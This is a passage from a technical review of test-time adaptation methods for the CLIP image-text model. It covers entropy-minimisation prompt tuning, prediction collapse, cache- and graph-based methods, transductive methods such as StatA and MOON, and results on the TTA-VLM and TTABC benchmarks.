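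They also tried a simple alternative that combines entropy with the share of the original image that each crop covers. It raised average accuracy across 15 datasets by about one point and improved accuracy on 14 of them. Measuring crop size needs no labels, as they say, but they chose the rule's two settings by accuracy on held-out labelled images, while the entropy baseline had no tuning. They also say that they can predict in advance which datasets will benefit, but their prediction compares correct with incorrect views, which also requires labels. Their negative finding about entropy is better supported than their proposed replacement.

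### Other parameters to update

TPT changes each text feature indirectly, through the prompt and the text encoder. Test-time prototype shifting (TPS) adds a learned vector directly to each class's text feature, so it can move the feature for "boxer" without moving the one for "pug", which a shared prompt cannot do. With 1,000 classes and 512 numbers per vector, TPS adjusts 512,000 numbers, many more than TPT, but the gradient no longer has to pass through the text encoder. TPS otherwise follows TPT, with 64 views, the same filter and a reset after each image.

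In Huang and colleagues' tests, TPS reached 58.47% on ImageNet-A, 6.4 points more than TPT. Some of this lead probably comes from the starting text features, which were built from many templates and GPT-4 descriptions for TPS but from "a photo of a" for TPT. TPS was already 3.9 points ahead at the smallest learning rate, where neither method moves far from its starting point. The filter also matters more for TPS, whose accuracy fell to 50.75% when all the views were used, while TPT's fell to 49.07%.

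PromptAlign adjusts prompts in both the image and text encoders. Alongside TPT's loss, it penalises differences between the statistics of the test views' internal features, such as their mean and variance, and statistics computed beforehand on ImageNet, which stands in for CLIP's unreleased training images. PromptAlign starts from MaPLe's prompts, which were trained on labelled images, so it does not learn from test images alone. On ImageNet-C, MaPLe scored 27.60%, adding TPT's loss gave 27.79%, and PromptAlign reached 28.75%. The alignment penalty therefore seems to add about one percentage point, and TPT's loss about 0.2.

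Other methods adapt the normalisation layers inside the encoders. Such a layer standardises a vector of features, then multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Adjusting only these scales and offsets changes about 40,000 numbers in the ViT-B/16 image encoder. In Bao and colleagues' simplified model of corruption, a gradient step that spreads the predicted classes apart lowers the scales of features that carry the shift shared by all images. It also raises the scales of features that carry the class signal, provided that the current predictions depend more on the class than on irrelevant detail.

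Tent, the oldest of these methods, takes a batch of different images, computes the entropy of each prediction, and lowers the average entropy. TPT averages the predictions before computing entropy, but Tent does not, because the images in its batch may show different classes. SAR ignores images with high entropy and looks for parameter values around which the loss changes little. DeYO also rearranges or covers parts of each image and learns only from images whose predicted class then becomes less probable, since this suggests that the prediction relied on the object's shape. BATCLIP adjusts both encoders and moves the average image vector of each predicted class towards that class's text feature.

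Tent, SAR, DeYO and BATCLIP all carry their changes from one batch to the next. On ImageNet-C, where CLIP scores 25.51% without adaptation, Huang and colleagues measured 26.94% for Tent, 31.62% for SAR and 34.98% for DeYO. These three adjust the same kind of parameter, so the choice of which images to learn from seems to explain most of the difference. BATCLIP changes more parameters but reached only 30.91%. None of the four gained as much as one point on the natural shifts. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, BATCLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 58.15% to 36.36%, so adapting these parameters can also do a lot of harm.

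### What happens without resets

A method that keeps its updates from one image to the next can learn from many images, but it also keeps its mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested this by running TPT on ImageNet-A without resetting the prompt between images and recording accuracy over successive windows of 500 images. In further runs, they used the labels to keep only the views that CLIP classified correctly, then replaced some of these with misclassified views of the same image. The loss was still the entropy of the prediction averaged over the views.

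| Accuracy in each 500-image window (%) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 15th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT without resets | 50.6 | 41.2 | 17.4 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Only correct views | 64.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| 20% replaced by incorrect views | 64.2 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| 50% replaced by incorrect views | 29.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
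| HisTPT | 49.8 | 49.4 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 |

TPT did well at first, but its accuracy fell below 10% within four more windows and ended near 3%. Less frequent resets made the decline worse. The same loss remained stable for the whole stream when the views were correct, and even when a fifth of them were wrong. The gradient formula suggests why there might be a threshold. As long as most views are right, the correct class usually has the highest average probability, and the step reinforces it. When half are wrong, an incorrect class can easily have the highest average, and the changed prompt then makes the same error more likely on the next image.

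HisTPT avoids the collapse by using a record of earlier prompts to steady each update. But its average over the stream was 47.8%, about the same as CLIP's without adaptation.

Huang and colleagues report only accuracy here, so the experiment does not show which classes the failing prompt predicted. However, a model can trivially reduce entropy to zero by assigning every image to "boxer" with certainty. TPT takes only one step before resetting, so it cannot get close to this outcome, but a method that keeps its changes can.

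Whether Tent raises or lowers accuracy depends on the kind of corruption. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted small photographs with ten classes. On images with changed brightness, Tent raised accuracy from 84.42% to 91.25%. On images with Gaussian noise, it lowered accuracy from 37.91% to 16.22%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Tent reinforces the model's confident predictions, which works better when more of them are right. Initial accuracy does not fully explain the results, however, since Tent also raised accuracy on pixelated images from 47.60% to 67.66%.

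### Why entropy minimisation can favour one class

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, link this failure to the shrinking spread of image vectors that Bao and colleagues measured under corruption. They argue that when all image vectors point in nearly the same direction, they tend to lie closest to the same text feature, and minimising entropy then pushes the predicted probability of that class close to 1.

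For the first step, suppose that every image vector in a batch lies within a distance ε of some common direction. Let k* be the class whose text feature is most similar to that direction, and let ρ be its lead in cosine similarity over the next class. Moving from the common direction to any actual image vector changes each similarity by at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. If ρ is greater than 2ε, every image in the batch gets the same top class. The softmax then gives a lower bound on the average probability of k* over the batch:

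average p(k*) ≥ 1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε) / τ)

The second step uses the definition of entropy, H, as the average of −log p(i) weighted by the probabilities p(i). H cannot be smaller than −log of the largest probability, so the largest probability is at least exp(−H). If k* is the most probable class for every image, its average probability is at least exp(−L), where L is the mean entropy over the batch. This lower bound is 61% at a mean entropy of 0.5 and 90% at 0.1, and it reaches 100% at zero. Each gradient step also raises the top logit of every image the most, so k* remains the top class as adaptation continues.

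The mathematics is sound, but its assumptions describe an extreme case. With 1,000 classes and CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the first bound guarantees 95% if the remaining lead ρ − 2ε is 0.10, which is very large because CLIP's similarities lie so close together. If the lead is 0.06, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing, although with ten classes the same lead would guarantee 97%.

The assumption that every image has the same top class also cannot hold for most batches at the start. CLIP still classifies a quarter of ImageNet-C correctly, which it couldn't do if it assigned one class to every image in a mixed batch. It is more plausible that corruption at first biases CLIP towards some classes, and that repeated entropy steps then increase the bias. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that predictions on images with artificial frost were concentrated on fewer classes than either the predictions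 on clean images or the true labels. Kang and Guo observed collapse in nearly all of the seven image-text models they tested, so it isn't unique to CLIP.

### Alternatives to plain entropy

One remedy is to reward varied predictions across the batch as well as confidence on each image. The usual measure is the mutual information between images and predicted classes, which is the entropy of the batch's average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose a batch contains two images. If CLIP assigns probability 1 to "boxer" for one and to "pug" for the other, the mutual information is 0.69. If it assigns probability 1 to "boxer" for both, or equal probability to every class for both, the mutual information is zero.

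Kang and Guo point out that this reward fades when it is most needed. If corruption makes all the predictions nearly identical, mutual information is close to zero whichever class they favour, so maximising it gives little reason to leave a collapsed state. Their method, CAMA, adds a penalty for straying from a reference distribution π over the classes. Up to a constant, its loss is

(average entropy of the predictions) + λ · KL(average prediction ‖ π)

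The KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. CAMA estimates π from the first few batches, before it changes any parameters. It uses class ranks rather than averaging CLIP's probabilities, because those probabilities already contain the bias. Each image's top class gets a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, and CAMA then evens out the result somewhat. It sets λ by comparing the gradients of the two terms, so that neither overwhelms the other.

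Suppose there are two classes, all predictions in a batch are identical, π is (0.6, 0.4) and λ is 2. Minimising entropy alone would drive the predictions to (1, 0) or (0, 1), while CAMA's loss is lowest at about (0.69, 0.31). Kang and Guo prove the general result that no class's probability drops to zero. This guarantee is modest, since a model that predicts (0.69, 0.31) for every image is still useless as a classifier. The experiments are more persuasive, with CAMA achieving the best accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of corrupted images, by up to 6.5 points. However, these tests reset the model whenever the type of corruption changed. The reference could also be misleading if the first batches were unusual, for example if they mostly showed boxer dogs.

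Kim and colleagues supplement CLIP with image vectors from DINOv2. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so they build each class's reference vector from the test images. For the class "boxer", they average the DINOv2 vectors of all images in the batch, weighted by each image's CLIP similarity to the text "a photo of a boxer". They then average the logits from the two models. DINOv2 stays fixed, which gives the adaptation a steadier basis. But the weights come from CLIP, so some of CLIP's errors can carry over to the DINOv2 classifier.

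The loss combines a confidence term and a variety term, but the least certain images in each batch count only towards the variety term. The method also lowers the scores of classes it has predicted too often. Kim and colleagues report gains of 4.8 points on ImageNet-C over the best CLIP-based method they compared, and of 3.5 and 3.7 points on two sets of small photographs. The compared methods did not use a second pretrained encoder, so the gains cannot be attributed to the loss alone. The variety term also favours equal use of all classes, which would be wrong for a stream of images mostly from one class.

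Local margin restoration, a method by Huang, Wang and colleagues, builds on the observation that the right class is often a close second. Suppose that an image of a boxer has similarities of 0.28 to beagle, 0.27 to boxer and 0.22 to pug. At temperature 0.01, the probabilities are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. Minimising entropy pushes the logit for beagle up by 0.20 and the logit for boxer down by 0.19, which suppresses the right class even though its similarity is only 0.01 lower.

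The new loss protects every class whose similarity is within 0.03 of the highest, here beagle and boxer. It raises the protected classes as a group, lowers the five strongest classes outside the group, and does not act on the rest. Boxer, the right class, now gets an upward push, but the push on each protected class grows with the square of its probability, so beagle gets about seven times as much. Even so, in tests the gap between the right class and CLIP's original wrong choice was smaller with this method than with Tent or Bao and colleagues' method.

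Protection of this kind does not prevent collapse by itself. On CIFAR-10-C it lowered average accuracy from 61.14% to 58.23%. The full method therefore also counts how often each class has been the top prediction and weakens the push for classes that have already had many. Adding this raised accuracy to 77.38%, and lowering the logits of classes with high average probability in recent batches brought it to 77.91%. On ImageNet-C, protection alone produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 24.52% to 33.27%, while the full method reached 36.08%. This is probably because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to each other, so a class ranked just below the top prediction is more often the correct one.

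Keeping these counts over the whole stream also makes the method less dependent on large batches. A batch of 64 images can contain at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its average prediction is a poor measure of the model's bias towards particular classes. With one image at a time, local margin restoration reached 34.66% accuracy on ImageNet-C, while BATCLIP was about 17 points lower.

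## Adapting text features and logits without gradient steps

A method can also leave CLIP's parameters unchanged and correct its text features or logits with evidence from more images. Some methods use other views of the test image, which contain only information already in the photograph. Others use earlier images from the stream, which can show how boxers look in pictures from this particular camera. However, the only labels for these images come from CLIP, and some are wrong.

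### Voting among views of one image

*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZERO, which makes 64 views of the image and keeps the most confident 10%, as TPT does. It then predicts the class that ranks first in the most remaining views. The method is named after the softmax temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, each view's top class gets all the probability, so averaging the predictions amounts to counting how many views rank each class first.

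A vote and an ordinary average can disagree when CLIP is much more confident on one view than on the rest. Suppose CLIP assigns boxer a probability of 0.55 and pug 0.45 on two views, but assigns pug 0.99 on a third. Pug has the higher average probability, 0.63, but boxer wins the vote two to one. Farina and colleagues prefer the vote because they found that cropping makes CLIP overconfident. On ImageNet, CLIP was slightly more accurate on the selected views than on the original images, but its confidence on those views was much too high.

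Farina and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the gradient step. The first is that minimising entropy rarely changes the leading class of the averaged prediction. Their proposition is that the leading class stays the same if the entropy is minimised and p̄ > δ, where p̄ is the average probability of that class and δ is the amount that this probability falls during the update.

This guarantee is weak because it only requires the leading class's probability after the update, p̄ − δ, to stay above zero. That is enough if the entropy falls to zero, because one class then has all the probability. But TPT takes a single step, which could move an average from (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) to (0.44, 0.46, 0.10). This lowers the entropy from 0.977 to 0.949 and meets the condition, yet changes the leading class. For a single step, the better evidence is empirical. Farina and colleagues found that the leading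 class largely stayed the same on ImageNet and the four natural shifts, and the audit by Sukumar and Thayasiyam also suggests this.

The second part is that the combined prediction is more accurate than a single one. Suppose there are two classes and N views, each of which is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that a majority is wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

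where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k views out of N. With five views and an error rate of 0.3, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. With an error rate of 0.6, it is wrong 68% of the time, so voting makes things worse. The threshold is less strict with many classes, because wrong votes can be split among several of them.

Independence is the weakest assumption, since all the views come from one photograph and can share a misleading background. Farina and colleagues acknowledge this, but they tested the argument by combining predictions for different photographs of the same class, which are much less dependent on each other than crops of one photograph. The argument also assumes that CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy. This roughly holds for whole images, where they measured an ECE below 0.1 on every dataset, but not for the crops.

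ZERO works well on natural shifts. Farina and colleagues report 61.35% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 54.77% for TPT and 47.87% for unadapted CLIP. But they found that every adaptation method they tried consistently failed on satellite images. Huang and colleagues also found that ZERO lowered accuracy on EuroSAT, from 42.02% to 37.20%, and lowered it more on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, from 13.25% to 3.78%. Their version of ZERO kept 30% of the views and created them with AugMix, whose extra distortions may have made the noisy images harder to recognise. Still, the drops are roughly what one would expect when CLIP misclassifies most of the views.

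*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced MTA, which combines the views before classifying them. It uses mean-shift to look for the point where their image vectors are most densely packed. From a starting point, MTA averages the vectors, giving nearby ones more weight, then moves to that average and repeats. A crop that contains only grass probably lies far from the others and has little effect. MTA also adjusts the weight of each view according to how similar the views' predictions are. Finally, it classifies the image by comparing the resulting point with the text features.

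### A cache of earlier images

TDA, the training-free dynamic adapter, is the standard example of a method that remembers earlier images. Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, designed it around two caches that grow as the test images arrive. For each new image, TDA does the following:

1. It computes CLIP's logits and the entropy of the prediction.
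2. It offers the image vector to the positive cache, under the class that CLIP predicts. Each class has room for three vectors. If they are all taken, the new vector replaces the one with the highest entropy, provided that its own entropy is lower.
3. If CLIP is moderately unsure, it offers the vector to the negative cache, which has room for two per class. With each vector, it records the classes to which CLIP gave a probability above 0.03.
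4. It compares the new image with the vectors in both caches and corrects the logits.

Let f be the new image's vector and fⱼ the vector of cached image j. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, the corrected logit of class c is

s_c / τ + 2 Σ_{j in positive cache of c} exp(−5(1 − cos(f, fⱼ))) − 0.117 Σ_{j in negative cache} m_jc exp(−(1 − cos(f, fⱼ)))

The first term is CLIP's own logit. In the last term, m_jc is 1 if class c was among the recorded classes for image j, and 0 otherwise. A positive entry identical to the new image adds 2 to the logit, as much as raising the image's similarity to the text feature by 0.02. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 adds 0.74, and one with 0.5 adds 0.16.

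The negative cache uses images whose top class is too uncertain to serve as a label. It lowers the scores of the classes that CLIP confused on similar images. The correct class is often among them, so its score can drop too, but each cache entry can subtract at most 0.117.

Suppose the classes are boxer and pug, and a new photograph of a boxer has a similarity of 0.25 to "boxer" and 0.26 to "pug". The logits are 25 and 26, so CLIP predicts "pug" with a probability of 0.73. The boxer cache holds two images with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the new photograph, and the pug cache holds two with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5. The negative cache is empty.

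| | CLIP's logit | Added by the cache | Corrected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 25 | 2 × (0.607 + 0.368) = 1.95 | 26.95 |
| Pug | 26 | 2 × (0.135 + 0.082) = 0.43 | 26.43 |

TDA predicts "boxer" with a probability of about 0.63. The new photograph looks much more like the earlier boxers than the earlier pugs, and this outweighs pug's small lead in CLIP's comparison with the text.

The same mechanism can spread a mistake. Suppose that early in the stream, CLIP classifies a brindle boxer as a pug with a probability of 0.993. The entropy is only 0.04, so the image enters the pug cache. Then a second brindle boxer arrives, with logits of 26 for boxer and 25.5 for pug, so CLIP alone would classify it correctly. But this image has a similarity of 0.95 to the cached mistake, which adds 1.56 to the pug logit. Its similarity to the only image in the boxer cache is 0.6, which adds 0.27 to the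 boxer logit. TDA therefore predicts pug, with a logit of 27.06 against 26.27 for boxer.

The cache pushes later images of brindle boxers toward the same wrong class until other images replace the misclassified one. That can take a long time because TDA replaces the entries with the highest entropy first, so confident mistakes like this one, which have very low entropy, stay in the cache longest.

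*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of caches and replaces them with one continually updated vector per class. Its method averaged 69.38% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.97% for TDA and 65.64% for CLIP. TDA still helps considerably on some unfamiliar subjects. Huang and colleagues found that TDA raised accuracy by 12 points, to 54.14%, on EuroSAT, where voting among views did harm. CLIP presumably doesn't recognize pasture well from above, and earlier satellite images can help correct this, while crops of the current image cannot.

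### Graphs, running averages and class proportions

TDA compares each new image directly with the cached ones. ECALP also lets labels pass from one image to another through a chain of similar images. It builds a graph in which text features and images are the points, and connects each image to its most similar texts and images. A text feature keeps its own class as its label, while an image repeatedly takes on a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. In the standard form of label propagation, the update is

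zᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where zᵢ holds image i's score for each class, and wᵢⱼ is larger the more similar points i and j are. Suppose that a new image is connected to the texts "boxer" and "pug" with a weight of 1 each, and to an earlier image with a weight of 2. If the earlier image has scores of 0.9 for boxer and 0.1 for pug, the new image gets (1 + 2 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.7 for boxer and 0.3 for pug. The texts alone would have left it undecided.

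In Huang and colleagues' tests, ECALP used the three nearest texts and eight nearest images and ran three rounds of updates. Labels, including wrong ones, can therefore pass from one image to another through intermediate images. For example, a photograph of a boxer from behind can get its label from a side view that got its label from a frontal portrait.

DOTA summarises the stream instead of storing individual images. For each class, it keeps a Gaussian distribution, which describes where the class's image vectors are centred and how widely they spread. The centre μₖ starts at the text feature of class k. When an image with vector f arrives and CLIP gives class k a probability of pₖ, DOTA updates the class's count nₖ and its centre. In simplified form,

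nₖ ← nₖ + pₖ

μₖ ← μₖ + (pₖ / nₖ)(f − μₖ)

If the boxer class has a count of 9 and a new image has probability 0.9 of being a boxer, the count becomes 9.9 and the class's centre moves one eleventh of the way towards the new image. DOTA updates the spread similarly, using squared distances to the centre. It then combines CLIP's logits with a score for how well the image fits each class's Gaussian. A misclassified image can drop out of TDA's cache but stays in DOTA's average, where its influence shrinks as the count grows.

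OnZeta corrects for classes that CLIP predicts too rarely. It adds a bonus bₖ to the logit of each class and adjusts it after every image. A simplified version of the rule is

bₖ ← max(0, bₖ + η(α/K − qₖ))

Here qₖ is the probability of class k after adding the bonus, and η is a step size that shrinks as the stream goes on. α sets the minimum share of the total probability that each of the K classes should receive. Huang and colleagues used α = 1, which sets the minimum at 1/K, so all the shares should be equal. OnZeta also learns a second reference vector for each class from the images.

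The bonus can help if CLIP has a bias against some class names and the classes are about equally common. But at a boxer show it lowers accuracy. Suppose that boxer and pug are the only classes, η is 0.5, and the first photograph of a boxer gets a probability of 0.1 for pug. The pug bonus rises by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2, and keeps rising as long as pug gets less than half of the probability. Once the bonus reaches 1, OnZeta labels a photograph as a pug unless CLIP gives boxer a probability above 0.73.

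### When classes are missing or arrive in blocks

Few methods assume equal class proportions as explicitly as OnZeta, but many work best when all the classes appear and arrive in a mixed order. If a stream begins with boxers, TDA fills the boxer cache first. When the first pug arrives, the cache can add up to 6 points to its boxer logit but hardly any to its pug logit. The positive cache holds only three images per class, so this limit stays the same however many boxers arrive.

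Label shift can be more damaging for transductive methods, which classify a whole batch together. Like clustering algorithms, many of them repeatedly estimate a typical image vector for each class and reassign each image to the class that fits it best. This goes wrong when the batch has no images of some class.

Suppose a batch contains 64 boxers and no pugs, and CLIP gives pug a probability of 0.001 on every image. The estimated centre of the pug class is the sum of the image vectors, weighted by these probabilities, divided by the sum of the probabilities. The division cancels the 0.001, so the pug centre is the average of the boxer vectors, and the method can no longer distinguish the two classes by their centres.

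StatA prevents this by tying each class to its text feature. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, model each class as a Gaussian and add a penalty, the KL divergence between a fixed Gaussian centred on the text feature and the one that StatA fits. Minimising the combined objective gives the centre

μₖ = βₖ vₖ + (1 − βₖ) tₖ, with βₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + α)

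where vₖ is the average vector of the images assigned to class k, tₖ is its text feature, and nₖ is the number of images for which k is currently the top class. Zanella and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments, so the text feature counts as much as one image. A class without images stays at its text feature, a class with one image moves halfway towards that image, and a class with nine moves 90% of the way to their average. In the batch of boxers, pug therefore stays where it started.

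StatA then updates the assignments. Image i's new probability for class k is proportional to

ŷᵢₖ · pᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ)

Here ŷᵢₖ is CLIP's original probability, pᵢₖ measures how well the image fits the class's Gaussian, and the sum is the support for class k from the other images, weighted by their similarity to image i. StatA alternates between the two updates until they converge. If most of the batch shows boxers, the sum favours boxer, so clear photographs can help StatA classify ambiguous ones. The sum also favours boxer for a single pug in that batch, and StatA can recognise the pug only if CLIP's original prediction and the Gaussian fit outweigh the sum.

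Zanella and colleagues tested StatA on ImageNet and the ten datasets in the fine-grained group, using batches with different numbers of classes. They compared it with three earlier transductive methods. EM-Dirichlet clusters CLIP's probabilities and penalises the use of many classes, ZLaP spreads labels over a graph, and TransCLIP fits Gaussians but does not tie their centres to the text features. The table gives the average accuracy over the 11 datasets.

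| Classes present | Batch size | CLIP | EM-Dirichlet | ZLaP | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 64 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 70.4 |
| 2–10 | 64 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 69.3 |
| 5–25 | 64 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 67.4 |
| 5–25 | 1,000 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| 25–50 | 1,000 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 52.2 | 62.0 | 69.8 |
| 50–100 | 1,000 | 65.2 | 33.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 69.0 |
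| All | Whole dataset | 65.2 | 29.5 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

Each of the earlier methods does well under the conditions it was designed for but can score far below unadapted CLIP under others. TransCLIP gains 5.1 points when given a whole dataset but loses 26.3 when a batch of 64 contains at most four classes. EM-Dirichlet has the opposite problem. StatA gains between 2.2 and 5.1 points in every row, though it is not always the best. MTA scores 66.6% throughout because it treats each image separately.

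Zanella and colleagues also tested streams in which each class's images arrive close together. Their results on these streams are milder than their conclusion that existing adaptation methods often reduce CLIP's original accuracy under realistic conditions. TDA averaged 67.7% on the most mixed stream and 66.6% when the classes arrived one after another, so its gain over CLIP shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4. Losses on single datasets could be larger. With the classes in sequence, Tent lost 11.3 points on EuroSAT, and DMN, another method that stores image features, lost 7.4 on Food101. StatA's average rose from 67.0% to 69.1% as the stream became more ordered.

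StatA uses the same anchor weight α for every class and batch, which is convenient but not always best. In Zanella and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, a larger α improved accuracy by 10 points or more when a batch of 64 contained few classes, while a smaller α could be better with many classes. The user does not know in advance how many classes a batch will contain.

MOON, introduced in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adjusts this balance automatically. It keeps StatA's basic design but replaces the Gaussian with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which describes how directions cluster around an average direction. This suits CLIP because its similarities depend only on the directions of vectors. The density for class k is proportional to exp(κₖ μₖ · f), where μₖ is the average direction and κₖ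 is larger when the images cluster more tightly around it.

MOON also gives each image a weight based on the entropy H of its prediction:

γᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ / log K

A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has a weight of 1, and one spread evenly over all K classes has a weight of 0. With 1,000 classes, an image split evenly between boxer and pug still has a weight of 0.90, because its entropy is only a tenth of the maximum. The weight therefore mainly reduces the influence of images whose predictions are spread over many classes, and has little effect on those split between two similarly likely classes. MOON uses CLIP's original predictions to set the strength of each class's anchor, which is meant to keep classes that are probably missing from the batch close to their text features.

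Huang, Liu and colleagues report that MOON improved on CLIP by 13.2% on average across ten ImageNet scenarios, and on the strongest competing method by 8.8%. On TTABC, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of adaptation methods for CLIP, StatA reached 53.51% and MOON 71.02% when all the images of one class arrived before the next class began. Most other methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP and got worse as the classes became more clustered.

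Jiazhen Huang is the first author of both the MOON paper and the benchmark, so the benchmark is not an independent test of MOON. The one-class-at-a-time stream also suits joint classification unusually well, because most batches contain only one or two classes and the clear images can help classify the ambiguous ones. An application would have to wait for a batch to fill to benefit, which may be fine for satellite photographs but less so for a camera that must respond to each image immediately.

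## What adaptation gains and costs under common test conditions

Papers that introduce an adaptation method usually report gains over older methods, but they often copy the older methods' results from other papers, which may have used different prompts or model files. Two benchmarks avoid this by running many methods in shared code. In both, adaptation typically adds a few points to CLIP's accuracy, and the best method depends on the kind of shift. In one of them, most methods also made CLIP's confidence a worse guide to whether its predictions were right.

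### The two benchmarks

TTA-VLM (Sheng et al., NeurIPS 2025) compares eight episodic and seven online methods on 15 datasets: ImageNet, its four natural shifts and the ten datasets in the fine-grained group. To isolate the effect of adaptation, it starts every method from the same model and the same single prompt. The episodic methods all receive 64 views of each image, made in the same way, and the online methods receive the images one at a time in a fixed order. It excludes methods that need a language model, an image generator or statistics from ImageNet.

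TTABC, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, covers more than 20 methods and adds corrupted images and label shift, where MOON did best. Its methods share code but keep more of their own settings. For example, most use a single prompt, but OnZeta starts from seven templates and TPS from many templates and GPT-4 descriptions. TTABC therefore compares complete methods as their developers intended them, while TTA-VLM comes closer to isolating the adaptation step. Huang and colleagues used one random seed for all experiments, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

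### The best method depends on the shift

The table shows average accuracy in TTABC for CLIP ViT-B/16. Huang and colleagues sometimes quote higher averages in their text for natural shifts, such as 64.46% for TPS, because these averages include ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Method | What it uses or changes | Natural shifts (%) | Fine-grained (%) | Corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No adaptation | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
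| TPT | Prompt | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| TPS | Text features | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| ZERO | Vote among views | 60.93 | 64.11 | 22.95 |
| TDA | Cache of earlier images | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| ECALP | Graph of earlier images | 60.21 | 68.03 | 29.76 |
| DOTA | Running averages of earlier images | 62.53 | 65.90 | 25.81 |
| OnZeta | Class proportions and averages | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |

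TPS gains 5.8 points on natural shifts but only 1.4 on the fine-grained datasets. OnZeta gains 5.6 points on the fine-grained datasets and about half as much on natural shifts. DeYO gains 9.5 points on corrupted images and less than one point elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues attribute the first two results to how well CLIP already represents the classes. In a natural shift, the classes are mostly ordinary objects that CLIP can recognise, so another view of the image or a small change to the text features may be enough. In a fine-grained dataset, CLIP may represent a class only roughly, and earlier images from the stream can add the missing information, whereas more crops of the same picture can't.

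A comparison in TTA-VLM supports this explanation. Sheng and colleagues tested DMN, which stores features of earlier images, with one view per image and with 64. On natural shifts, DMN with one view scored 57.78%, barely above CLIP's 57.20%, and the extra views raised it to 62.52%. On the fine-grained datasets, the memory alone raised accuracy from 63.71% to 66.18%, and the extra views added only 0.6 points. DOTA's good result on natural shifts fits this pattern less well, since DOTA relies on earlier images.

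The averages also hide large differences between datasets. EuroSAT alone accounts for 44% of TDA's average gain on the ten fine-grained datasets, and TDA's gain on the other nine averages 1.7 points. ImageNet-A similarly raises the average for the natural shifts. TPS gains 10.6 points on ImageNet-A but 3.2 on ImageNet-V2, so a user with photographs like those in ImageNet-V2 should expect a much smaller gain than the average.

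TPT barely changes CLIP's average accuracy on corrupted images because its losses and gains cancel out. It loses about four points on each of the three types of random noise and gains about one point on average over the other twelve corruptions. ZERO, TPS and MTA also fall below unadapted CLIP on Gaussian noise, perhaps because, like TPT, they rely on altered views of an image that is already hard to read. BATCLIP, which adjusts normalisation layers, raises accuracy on Gaussian noise from 13.25% to 19.37%.

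Image order changed scores by at most 1.7 points in the four online methods that Huang and colleagues tested, with the largest difference for ECALP on food photographs. They sorted the images by the entropy of CLIP's original prediction. On ImageNet-A, TDA scored 49.51% when the easy (low-entropy) images came first and 48.11% when the hard ones did. These differences are much smaller than the effect of letting TPT keep its prompt changes without resets.

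### Views, filters and gradient steps

Huang and colleagues also changed one part of TPT and TPS at a time to see where the gains come from. The table shows how many points each change added to accuracy on ImageNet-A.

| Change | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|
| More views of each image | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Keeping the most confident 10% of views instead of all | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Plain crops and flips instead of AugMix | 1.7 | 3.5 |
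| Learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.0001 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 gradient steps instead of one | 4.1 | 0.7 |

A stricter filter helps more. For TPS, keeping half of the views instead of all adds 3.8 points, and keeping a tenth instead of half adds another 4.0. Ranking the views by their highest class probability instead of entropy works slightly less well, and TPS scores 1.6 points lower this way when it keeps a tenth of the views.

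Huang and colleagues conclude that the views matter more than the optimisation. This is convincing for TPS, which gains almost nothing from further steps, and 20 steps take seven times as long as one. For TPT, however, the extra steps added slightly more than either the extra views or the filter. The contributions in the table's rows also depend on each other, so they cannot be added up. TPT and TPS learn from the views only through the gradient step, so better views help little if the step is tiny, and a larger step does harm if the views are bad.

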